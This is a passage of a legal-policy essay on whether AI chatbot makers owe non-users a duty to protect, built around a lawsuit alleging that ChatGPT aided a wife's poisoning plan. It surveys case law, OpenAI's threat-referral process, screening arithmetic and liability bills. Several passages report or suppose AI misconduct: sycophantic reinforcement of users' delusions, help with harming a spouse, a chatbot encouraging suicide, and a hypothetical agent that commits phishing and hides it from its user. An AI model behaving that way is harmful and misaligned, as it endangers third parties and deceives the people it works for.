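*Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) describes two kinds of relationship that can give a defendant a duty to protect. One is with the injured person, who has a right to expect protection, as a hotel guest does. The other is with the dangerous person, whose conduct the defendant can control. Gates had no relationship with OpenAI in this matter, so he would have to rely on the company's relationship with his wife.

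The athletes in *Brown* sued USA Taekwondo and the US Olympic Committee. A California appeals court let the claims continue against USA Taekwondo, which registered coaches and could bar the abusive one from its competitions. The claim against the Olympic Committee failed because the committee could pressure USA Taekwondo but had no direct control over the coach.

Like USA Taekwondo, OpenAI can ban people. But barring a coach from competitions reduces his access to young athletes, while banning Cheryl Gates from ChatGPT would not have kept her away from her husband's drinks. A ban would have cut off the alleged advice, which helps James Gates only if the advice made a difference. A therapist also has limited control over an outpatient, but can start proceedings to have the patient committed.

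Courts have been reluctant to find special relationships online. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying fentanyl-laced heroin from someone he met on a discussion website. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, found that the site had no special relationship with him, even though he was a user. The court stressed that the site treated all its users' messages alike. ChatGPT writes a different reply to each user, which gives Gates some basis for distinguishing the case.

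In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), Doe's lawyers avoid this problem by relying on *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001). In that case, an officer made a driver stop in the median of a freeway, where a truck hit the car. The court didn't require a special relationship because the officer's own act had exposed the people in the car to a third person's careless driving. Doe can point to a similar act by OpenAI, which restored her stalker's account after its own systems had flagged him. The public record shows no comparable act by OpenAI in Gates's case, apart from what ChatGPT wrote.

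### Arguments for extending the duty

The best argument for extending *Tarasoff* is that a chatbot maker may be the only one able to act. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) describes a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his ex-girlfriend and, in some conversations, that she didn't know about the threats. OpenAI's software flagged him, human reviewers read the conversations, and the company told the FBI. Detectives compared the chat logs with text messages he had sent her, and deputies arrested him about six days after the local sheriff's office received the records. He pleaded guilty to three charges and got eight years of probation.

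Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her. But the case shows that a company can sometimes identify a private threat against a particular person and get the police to act before anyone is hurt.

Lior also argues that a duty to warn should be easier to justify for chatbot makers than for therapists, because chatbot makers generally have weaker duties of confidentiality. A therapist who warns a victim breaks confidentiality that the law otherwise enforces, and the *Tarasoff* court thought safety could justify even that. Altman has compared conversations with a chatbot to therapy and suggested that they deserve similar protection. According to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo replied that confidentiality would not necessarily cover a case of pending harm. If OpenAI wants the privacy rules that apply to therapists,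 it will have trouble explaining why it should not also have their duty to protect.

A duty of this kind would also let a court avoid the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product. Lior notes that the court could instead ask the more familiar question of whether a company that had enough warning signs took reasonable steps.

### Arguments against it

The *Tarasoff* judges disagreed about whether anyone can predict violence. Justice Mosk agreed that these therapists could be liable because they had predicted violence, but he objected to holding therapists liable for failing to predict it. A moderator who reads a few flagged pages has less information than a therapist who has met the patient. Fortune (2026) makes the same point about AI systems and the people who check their flags, and warns that misread signals could lead to suspended accounts and reports to the authorities.

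Such a report can seriously harm the user. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the boy's life, but if the lawyer is right about the replies, investigators could not see what the farmer was responding to.

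Another objection is that people will stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. Justice Clark made this argument about therapy in his *Tarasoff* dissent, warning that a duty to warn would increase violence because fewer dangerous people would get treatment. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) gives this some support, estimating that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5 percent. The estimate needs caution because the effect is surprisingly large, given that most killers are not in therapy. It is also unclear how well it applies to chatbots, since people discouraged from seeing a therapist may go untreated, while discouraging someone from confiding in a chatbot that reinforces delusions might do some good.

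Warning the target directly could also be dangerous in a violent marriage. People who live with an abusive partner sometimes fantasize about killing that partner, and a warning from OpenAI could provoke the partner to attack the user. A reviewer at OpenAI could not have found out whether Cheryl Gates's stated fear of her husband was justified. In such a case, telling the police is safer because officers can speak to both people.

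Federal law may also count against a duty to warn the target. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that American and Canadian law allow companies to disclose personal information to government officials in an emergency but don't require it. The American provision is part of the Stored Communications Act, which has no equivalent for warning a private person. If the act applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI could have called the Charlotte police but might have broken the law by telling James Gates what his wife had typed. In December, Judge Corley ruled that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies, which weakens this objection but doesn't settle it.

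Lior also worries that a broad duty would encourage companies to monitor conversations less, if only those that monitor can be liable for what they find. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense, and therefore favors a duty limited to conversations that automated systems have already flagged. That limit would protect privacy, but it would exclude anyone whose danger the systems missed, possibly including Gates.

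### How a company learns of a danger

A company might know about a dangerous user because someone told it or because its own systems flagged the account. In other cases, the evidence is in the chat logs but nobody has looked at it. The case for a duty is weaker the less the company actually knows.

Doe has the best evidence that someone told OpenAI, because she wrote to the company and it answered. OpenAI invites such reports, and its *Transparency & content moderation* says that the company responds to notices from outsiders and aims to review them as quickly as possible. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeals court held that a therapist can have a duty to act on a threat reported by the patient's father. A judge could use that decision to reject any argument that only the user's own words count.

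OpenAI's reply to Doe, which her lawyers say promised "appropriate action," could support a separate claim. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman complained to Yahoo about fake profiles of her that her former boyfriend had posted, and an employee allegedly promised to have them removed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked her negligence claim but not a claim based on the promise. Doe would still need to show that OpenAI's reply was definite enough to count as a promise and that she relied on it.

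Flags are harder to classify because they vary. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, people read the conversations. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a summary of press reports by the plaintiffs' firm Edelson PC, says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. The law generally treats what employees learn in their work as known to the company. Lior calls this a relatively straightforward case for a duty.

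Whether the company knew is less clear in *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026. A father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son, Jonathan, to kill himself. Lior reports that, according to the complaint, the account was flagged 38 times in five weeks but never restricted or suspended. If no employee opened those flags, they show that Google could easily have known, but not that it did.

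Mubasher, a lawyer who discussed Doe's case with the Daily Journal's Twomey, said the decision to restore her stalker's flagged account was harder for the company to defend because a human being made it "with full information." That assumes the reviewer saw the violent material, which Doe has not yet shown.

If the only signs of danger were in chat logs that no one at the company had reviewed, a plaintiff has to argue that the company should have been checking them. This amounts to a duty to monitor every user, and it resembles the liability for failing to predict a patient's violence that California abolished for therapists in 1985.

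Published accounts of Gates's complaint mention no outside warning and no flag on his wife's account before he fell ill. They describe messages that ChatGPT received and answered. As reported, then, his case concerns danger that appeared in the chat logs, though the date of the ban could change that. Gates took the handwritten note to the police in September 2025, after both alleged poisonings, so any warning it led detectives to give OpenAI would have come too late to prevent them.

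He might argue that ChatGPT itself knew, since it processed his wife's messages and replied to them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law on acting for others, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. On that approach, OpenAI did not know information that only the model processed. The *Restatement* was written long before software could hold a conversation about a marriage, and a judge might be open to reconsidering the point.

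### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI was already referring some users to the police before Tumbler Ridge. According to Gizmodo, software sent conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could notify the police if they found an imminent threat. Edelson PC says the policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." OpenAI decided that the account it banned in June 2025 didn't meet that standard.

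After the shooting, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's artificial intelligence minister. She said the company had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, method and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. O'Leary wrote that the work with outside experts began "several months ago," so by the company's account the revision began before the shooting. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts.

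OpenAI gave a fuller description in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and reasoning models, look for signs of a violation.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's past behavior.
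3. Staff dismiss the case, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation with structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

That was still the published threshold in early December 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) summarizes additional measures the company announced in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

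The word "imminent" could be a problem for someone in Gates's position, because a poisoning can take weeks to prepare and may have no fixed date. Cheryl Gates's alleged research lasted almost three months. The newer criteria would let a reviewer refer a user who has not mentioned timing, but only if the risk seems imminent. The published process also does not provide for warning the intended target, although California expects therapists to do so.

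OpenAI can change these rules at any time. Twenty-one state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI and other companies on December 3, asking for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms and police referrals for serious threats. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police. This is hard to reconcile with the April statement, in which OpenAI says without qualification that it notifies the police once the threshold is met. But OpenAI decides when the threshold is met, and no outsider checks its decisions.

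OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or concerned threats to a particular person. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. The periods differ, but OpenAI now seems to contact the police about dangerous users much more often than governments send it emergency requests. It has promised a report on its safeguards in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing error rates for referrals.

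Anthropic follows a similar process but has published less detail about it. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two referrals about users of the company's chatbot, Claude. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The user told a reporter that he had been joking, and as of early September he had not been arrested or charged. The other user, a Florida woman, threatened to attack a sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her, and she told them that she used Claude as a diary.

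Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for publishing no threshold for deciding when to speak up, but doesn't argue that it should have stayed silent. A published threshold would help a court judge whether a company had followed its own standards. Plaintiffs could also quote it against the company, which may discourage companies from being specific.

### The arithmetic of screening

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms when real plotters are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has one billion users and 1,000 of them are planning to kill someone. A detector that catches 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag about a million, so only one alarm in about 1,100 would be real.

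A company that sent every alarm to the police would overwhelm them, so human review is very important. Suppose reviewers recognize 80 percent of the real plotters they see. The table shows how the result changes with the rate at which they wrongly refer harmless users to the police.

| Stage | Real plotters | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | About 1,000,000 |
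| Referred, if reviewers wrongly refer 1 in 100 | 720 | About 10,000 |
| Referred, if reviewers wrongly refer 1 in 1,000 | 720 | About 1,000 |

Even if reviewers did well at this hard job and wrongly referred only one harmless user in 100, only about one referral in 15 would concern a real plotter. If they wrongly referred one in 1,000, about 42 percent of referrals would concern real plotters. For most referrals to be correct, reviewers would have to wrongly refer fewer than one harmless user in about 1,400. At either of the first two error rates, 280 of the 1,000 plotters would not be referred, because the detector missed 100 and reviewers wrongly cleared another 180.

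A large AI company could afford to have people review the alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, reading a million conversations would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for a little over 90 full-time reviewers. The burden on harmless people is a stronger objection than the cost. Strangers would read the private conversations of about a million of them, and the company might wrongly report thousands.

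These numbers support Lior's preference for a narrow duty. They are also a good defense for a company accused of failing to catch a particular user, because even careful review will miss some. They are a weaker defense once a reviewer has read a specific plan to harm a specific person, because the company is then no longer searching among a billion people.

A warning from outside the company improves the odds even more. Suppose 10,000 people each report a different user for threatening them, and 500 of those users are planning violence. Many of the others will be angry or unstable, so assume that the company's checks wrongly confirm 5 percent of them, 50 times the detector's error rate in the first example. If the checks still catch 90 percent of the users planning violence, the company would confirm 450 real threats and 475 false ones. Nearly half of its referrals would then be correct,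 and it would have to read only 10,000 accounts.

A duty to investigate such reports would therefore be much easier to justify than a duty to search everyone's conversations. It would have helped Doe, but it would not have protected Gates from the alleged July poisoning, because by every published account he did not suspect his wife until he was ill.

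## The view that legislatures should make developers liable to non-users

Gates's claims depend on judges applying old rules to a chatbot. A legislature could instead pass a law making AI developers pay for harm to non-users, even if the developers were not careless. Gabriel Weil makes the main argument for such a law in *The case for AI liability* (2025).

Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, argues that customers have leverage over a company that non-users lack. Users harmed by a chatbot can switch to a competitor, demand compensation or stop using chatbots. The developer earns revenue and the user gets useful answers, but non-users bear some of the harm. Weil therefore expects developers to spend too little on protecting non-users unless the law makes developers pay for that harm.

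Gates's allegations suggest that competition could even reward less safe chatbots, because a user who wants help hurting someone will prefer a chatbot that provides it. But users' leverage over developers can also be weak, because a person whose delusions a chatbot confirms has little reason to stop using it.

Weil doubts that negligence law can correct this. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip justified driving such a heavy vehicle. He expects courts to ask AI companies only whether they followed established safety practices. Strict liability, which some states already allow if a chatbot is a product, would give developers a financial reason to take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents.

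### The Rhode Island bill

Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 of 2025, which Senator Victoria Gu sponsored. The text of its House companion, H 5224, appears in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025).

The bill covers only very large models. A model qualifies if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) also qualifies if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and computing costing more than $10 million. Copies and lightly modified versions count too. OpenAI has not published these figures for GPT-4o, so a plaintiff might need the company's internal records to show that the model qualified.

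The bill would make the developer of a covered model strictly liable for injuries to non-users if the injury would count as actual harm in a negligence case. It excludes defamation, so it would not have helped Mark Walters, the radio host.

Under the bill, the plaintiff would have to show that the model caused the injury through conduct that would be negligent, an intentional civil wrong or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" did it. Some of those wrongs require a state of mind, such as intent, so the bill presumes that the model had whatever state of mind a person acting the same way would have had. A developer could offer evidence against that presumption, but could not argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

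Gates might meet these conditions if the model was large enough. A person who knowingly writes someone a plan for poisoning a spouse could be guilty of a crime.

Although the bill was written specifically for non-users, its next condition would probably exclude Gates. The user must not have intended the model's conduct or been able to reasonably anticipate it. Gates alleges that his wife got help with a poisoning she was planning, so on his own account she wanted that help. The sponsors' press release, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), confirms that developers would not be liable for harm caused by a user's intentional or negligent behavior.

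He might be able to get around the exclusion, because it refers to what the model did and not to the injury. He also alleges that ChatGPT amplified his wife's delusions, which she presumably did not intend. If she couldn't have anticipated it either, this claim might survive. He would still have to show that a human confidant who behaved the same way would have been negligent, and that the amplification was a sufficiently direct cause of the alleged poisoning. The estate of Suzanne Adams could make this argument more easily, because the reported allegations in her case concern her son's beliefs and not a plan.

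The bill also gives developers two defenses. A developer can show that its model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function, or that the injury came from a "capabilities failure," meaning that the model performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a person. Neither defense would help a developer much in a case about a poisoning plan.

The Senate Judiciary Committee recommended on March 18, 2025, that the bill "be held for further study." FastDemocracy's tracker page, *SB 358* (2025), lists no later action.

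### Why the bill leaves out deliberate harm

Weil designed the bill for cases in which nobody might otherwise be liable. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The user has done nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. If the user were a criminal, the victims could at least sue the user.

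But that person may be dead or unable to pay. Adams's son and the Tumbler Ridge shooter both killed themselves. An alleged target also has no more leverage over OpenAI than someone who receives a phishing email. Weil's reasoning about non-users therefore supports a broader law than the bill he helped write.

Weil's earlier essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, goes further. It proposes that courts treat developing the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. One of his examples involves deliberate misuse, in which a person gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam. But Weil justifies the comparison by pointing out that nobody fully understands these powerful systems, and a court could decide that advice about a poisonous shrub has little to do with that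 danger.

### Other liability bills

Rhode Island legislators tried again in February 2026 with H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). It has no size threshold and covers injuries to users as well as non-users, but it still excludes conduct that the user intended. It also makes the two defenses absolute, so they would defeat claims under existing law. A person in Gates's position would therefore gain no new claim in Rhode Island and could lose an ordinary negligence claim. The defenses still refer to a "covered model", but the bill no longer defines that phrase, so it is unclear which models they would apply to.

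New York's A8833, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), closely follows the first Rhode Island bill, including the exclusion.

The federal AI LEAD Act looks more useful to Gates. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it would classify AI systems as products under federal law. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says individuals could sue within four years, even over harm that occurred before the act passed. Neither description limits the right to sue to users, so a non-user could probably sue.

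The act would override state laws that conflict with it, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. North Carolina's ban on strict liability might then no longer apply to Gates. But the act would cover only suits filed after it became law, so he would have to file again. OpenAI could also still argue that Cheryl Gates's alleged crime was the real cause of his injury. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by early January 2027, when this Congress ends.

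In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It is the federal proposal aimed most directly at non-users, but how much it would help Gates would depend on how the final wording treats deliberate crimes.

Hawley also plans a bill on attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would do little to help someone who alleges that a chatbot gave harmful advice.

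Several states are considering bills based on the model legislation in *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). It declares chatbots to be products and makes providers liable for injuring "a user," even if they took all reasonable care. It defines a user as "any natural person, regardless of age," which, read literally, includes James Gates. But it also gives users a right to see their own chat logs and requires notices telling them that they are talking to a machine. These provisions make sense only for people who use the chatbot, so a judge could interpret "user" either way.

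Illinois's HB 5044, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), copies both the liability rule and the definition. New Jersey's A5607 also refers to injury "to a user," according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). An Assembly committee approved A5607 on October 19 by 5 votes to 1, with one abstention. Legislators could remove the doubt by writing "person" instead of "user" in the liability clause.

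Two other proposals deal only with disasters and would not affect a case about one alleged poisoning. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for events such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

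| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Could a non-user sue? | Would it cover harm the user intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island S 358 and H 5224 | S 358 held for study in March 2025; no reported passage of either | Yes | No |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Introduced in February 2026; no reported passage | Yes | No |
| New York A8833 | Returned to committee in January 2026 | Yes | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced; no reported vote | Probably | Possibly, if the product was a close enough cause |
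| CLAIM Act | Draft | Yes | Depends on the final wording |
| Illinois HB 5044 | Introduced in February 2026; no reported passage | Arguable | Not expressly excluded |
| New Jersey A5607 | In the Assembly Appropriations Committee | Doubtful | Unclear |

The state bills probably wouldn't apply to Gates's case, because new liability laws generally don't cover past events unless the legislature clearly says they do.

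### Companion-chatbot laws

The chatbot laws states have passed mostly protect users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social or emotional needs. If users might mistake the chatbot for a person, operators must tell them it is an AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. Minors get additional protections.

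The law lets any person injured by a violation sue, so in theory a non-user could. But its safety rules are narrower, and an operator can follow every rule about self-harm while its chatbot helps someone plan to hurt another person. Gates would also have to argue that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot, and the alleged poisoning happened before the law took effect.

Newer legislation also focuses on people who use chatbots. New York lawmakers passed a bill in June 2026 restricting chatbots that discuss mental health with minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). In April, Hanson's *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (2026) said 25 states were considering liability for companies that fail to protect "consumers who interact with chatbots."

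### Enforcement by a state

A state can sue a chatbot maker without showing that the company owed a duty to any particular person. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair business practices. He also accuses them of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights or safety of the public. The state alleges that OpenAI's conduct led to mass shooters being "aided and abetted in deadly rampages." It asks the court to stop the practices and hold Altman personally liable. This suit is separate from the private ones over the Florida State shooting.

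Much of the deception claim concerns what OpenAI told its customers. Florida cites advertising that presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of experts with doctorates "in your pocket." A deception claim doesn't fit Gates well, since he does not allege that advertising misled him. The nuisance claim fits non-users better because it concerns harm to the public, which includes them.

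One of Florida's allegations overlaps with Gates's. The state says that ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default and draws on past conversations, reinforced whatever personal information users shared. If the state obtains internal documents about that feature and they become public, Gates could use them to support his claim that ChatGPT became an echo chamber. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs and lawmakers to use Florida's suit as a guide. But Florida is not suing on Gates's behalf, and he can't make North Carolina bring a similar case.

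Uthmeier is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Rinkerman traces it and the related civil cases to incidents in which a chatbot allegedly gave guidance on injuring people. A prosecutor who accuses a company of aiding a crime would generally have to prove that someone there knowingly helped, which is difficult if only software processed the messages. No charges had been reported by early December.

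In September Uthmeier called for a law against companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes. It would include heavy fines, outside monitors and payments to victims, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Unlike the Rhode Island bills, his proposal targets the kind of case Gates alleges, in which the user wanted the chatbot's help.

### Objections and replies

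The trade group TechNet (2026) told Rhode Island legislators that liability "regardless of the degree of care" would remove the incentive to invest in safety. This argument is unconvincing because a developer that pays for every injury saves money by preventing injuries. The more serious risk is that developers would become too cautious. Weil replies that liability would slow AI down only when the expected harm approaches the benefits.

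That reply assumes that the developer receives most of the benefit, which often isn't true. If a parent using the free version of ChatGPT asks whether a plant their child has chewed is poisonous, the answer may be valuable to the family but earns OpenAI almost nothing. A company that had to pay whenever someone misused such answers might refuse to give them. Limiting liability to cases where the chatbot gave tailored help with hurting someone would reduce this problem.

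Ramakrishnan, writing in a Yale law journal, warns that the threat of lawsuits could discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, and argues for regulation before harm occurs. Strict liability may discourage this work less than negligence would, since a plaintiff doesn't need to prove that the company knew of a danger. But the company's internal research could still help plaintiffs prove causation or win punitive damages. Weil prefers liability to regulation partly because regulators know less than developers about how to make AI safe.

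TechNet also objects that H 8052 defines "developer" too broadly. The $100 million threshold in the 2025 bill protected most small developers, but under H 8052 even a small company that fine-tunes a model could be liable. TechNet says the bill would also discourage the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers of these models can't ban users or update copies that other people are running. Weil would still hold some of them responsible, because they can decide not to release a model that is easy to misuse.

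Some opponents want Congress to override state AI laws so that companies don't face different rules in each state. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a draft that would do this and create a federal duty of care. Weil answers that strict liability gives companies no compliance rules to follow, so little could differ between states. Gates's case is a counterexample, because his chances of winning could depend heavily on whether California or North Carolina law applies.

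The objection closest to Gates's case is that companies should not pay for other people's crimes. The industry group NetChoice (2026) made a similar point against the Illinois bill, arguing that fraud and negligence laws already hold bad actors accountable. Congress accepted the objection for guns in 2005, when it protected manufacturers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. Weil argues that AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse some harmful requests, while no one can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder. His argument is persuasive when a user describes a plan to poison a particular person, but less so when a user asks a general question about oleander.

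A law could also make both the developer and the user liable and let the developer recover from the user what it paid. OpenAI would then bear the full loss only when the user couldn't pay, though it would have to pay for pursuing the user.

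## Whether safeguards for vulnerable users would have caught this case

James Gates has reportedly said that his wife wasn't a typical vulnerable user, meaning someone at higher risk because of age, distress, mental illness or dependence on the chatbot. The Daily Pioneer describes her early questions as routine ones about work and the household, which supports his view. If OpenAI designed its protections mainly for teenagers and people in crisis, they were unlikely to flag her.

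The remark could hurt Gates's case as well as help it, because a company is easier to blame for overlooking a suicidal teenager than for overlooking a professional with an unhappy marriage.

Many other suits against OpenAI describe users whose vulnerability was more obvious. Good Morning America reports that Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old on the autism spectrum, accuses ChatGPT of preying on his "vulnerabilities" and feeding his belief that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who told the chatbot about his delusions and says it made them worse. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026)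 notes that many of the states' claims resemble those Meta had recently settled.

Clinicians have defined vulnerable users in a similar way. An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) lists people with severe psychiatric illness, conspiracy theorists, extremists, young people and older adults as those who most need a chatbot to challenge their beliefs. It describes chatbots as excellent at supporting people with everyday stress. A woman complaining about her marriage would have seemed like someone a chatbot could help.

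A user can be dangerous to others without being vulnerable. The Florida Attorney General's complaint lists mass shooters whom ChatGPT allegedly aided separately from "vulnerable people" whom it allegedly encouraged into suicide. Some plaintiffs also stress how ordinary the user was. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, Sam Nelson's mother calls him a "smart, happy, normal kid." That case is less like Gates's because Nelson was both the user and the person who died.

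### What the safeguards look at

OpenAI's safeguards use different information: who the user is, the user's apparent state of mind, what the user asks for, and how the conversations change over time. Several of these safeguards did not exist on July 12, 2025, the date of the first alleged poisoning.

The safeguards based on who the user is mostly protect minors. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when it can't be used, and receive an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. In January 2026 the company began predicting whether users were under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active, and the user's stated age. Users whose age is uncertain get the teenage version of ChatGPT until they prove they are adults. Neither measure would have affected Cheryl Gates, an adult with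 two children.

In mid-2025, safeguards based on the user's **state of mind** focused on suicide. OpenAI had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to refer Americans to the 988 crisis line. On August 4, 2025, it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it added reminders to take breaks. In September it began sending conversations that showed acute distress to slower models that reason before they answer. By December, OpenAI was citing this rerouting in its public defense, according to WTOP's *Open AI, Microsoft face lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025). In April 2026 the company told Bloomberg Government that it had also improved ChatGPT's training to recognize distress, "de-escalate conversations" and direct people to help offline.

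The main safeguard based on what the user asks is refusal. In July 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited people from using its services to harm themselves or others, and the company had trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for help doing so. Refusals can protect a non-user whether or not the user is ill, lonely or lying.

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after the July illness and 11 days before the second alleged poisoning. It had trained older models to judge the request, then either answer or refuse. It trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its own answer, so that it could explain a dangerous subject in general terms and leave out the details someone would need to cause harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that this improved safety, especially for questions with both innocent and harmful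 uses. Gates's suit concerns GPT-4o, and no public account shows whether his wife ever used GPT-5.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already covered harm to others. Under the February 2025 version, a model was allowed to try to prevent imminent harm, but only within the conversation, for example by giving safety advice or contact details for the authorities. It was supposed to avoid accusing a user without conclusive evidence, and to avoid sycophancy, which GPT-4o was known for.

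In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026), OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including harm minimization. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The company reasons that more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. A general commitment to minimizing harm covers a user's husband as well as the user. But the model still has to judge how suspicious a question about a shrub is, and GPT-4o allegedly misjudged it.

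Safeguards based on **how conversations change** were the least developed in mid-2025. OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory feature that April, so the chatbot could already draw on a user's past conversations. But in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on August 26, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer.

The case of Allan Brooks suggests that better monitoring was already possible. Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, had used ChatGPT as a "resource tool" for more than two years and had no history of mental illness, according to the lawsuit described by Fortune (2025). He then allegedly developed delusions during long conversations with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analyzed about 200 of the chatbot's messages to Brooks using classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop and had released in March 2025. Adler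 reported in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that more than 85 percent of the messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks.

Adler's method examines what the chatbot writes, so it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the user is deluded. But it would also flag many harmless conversations where the chatbot comforts someone after a bad day. These false alarms matter less if they only make ChatGPT less agreeable, which is a far smaller intrusion than a wrongful police referral.

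OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT end chats with users who seem fixated on violence might not help in a case like this one, because a person can ask about a poisonous plant calmly.

| What the safeguard looks at | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | A stated age, but no parental controls or age prediction | Parental controls and age prediction |
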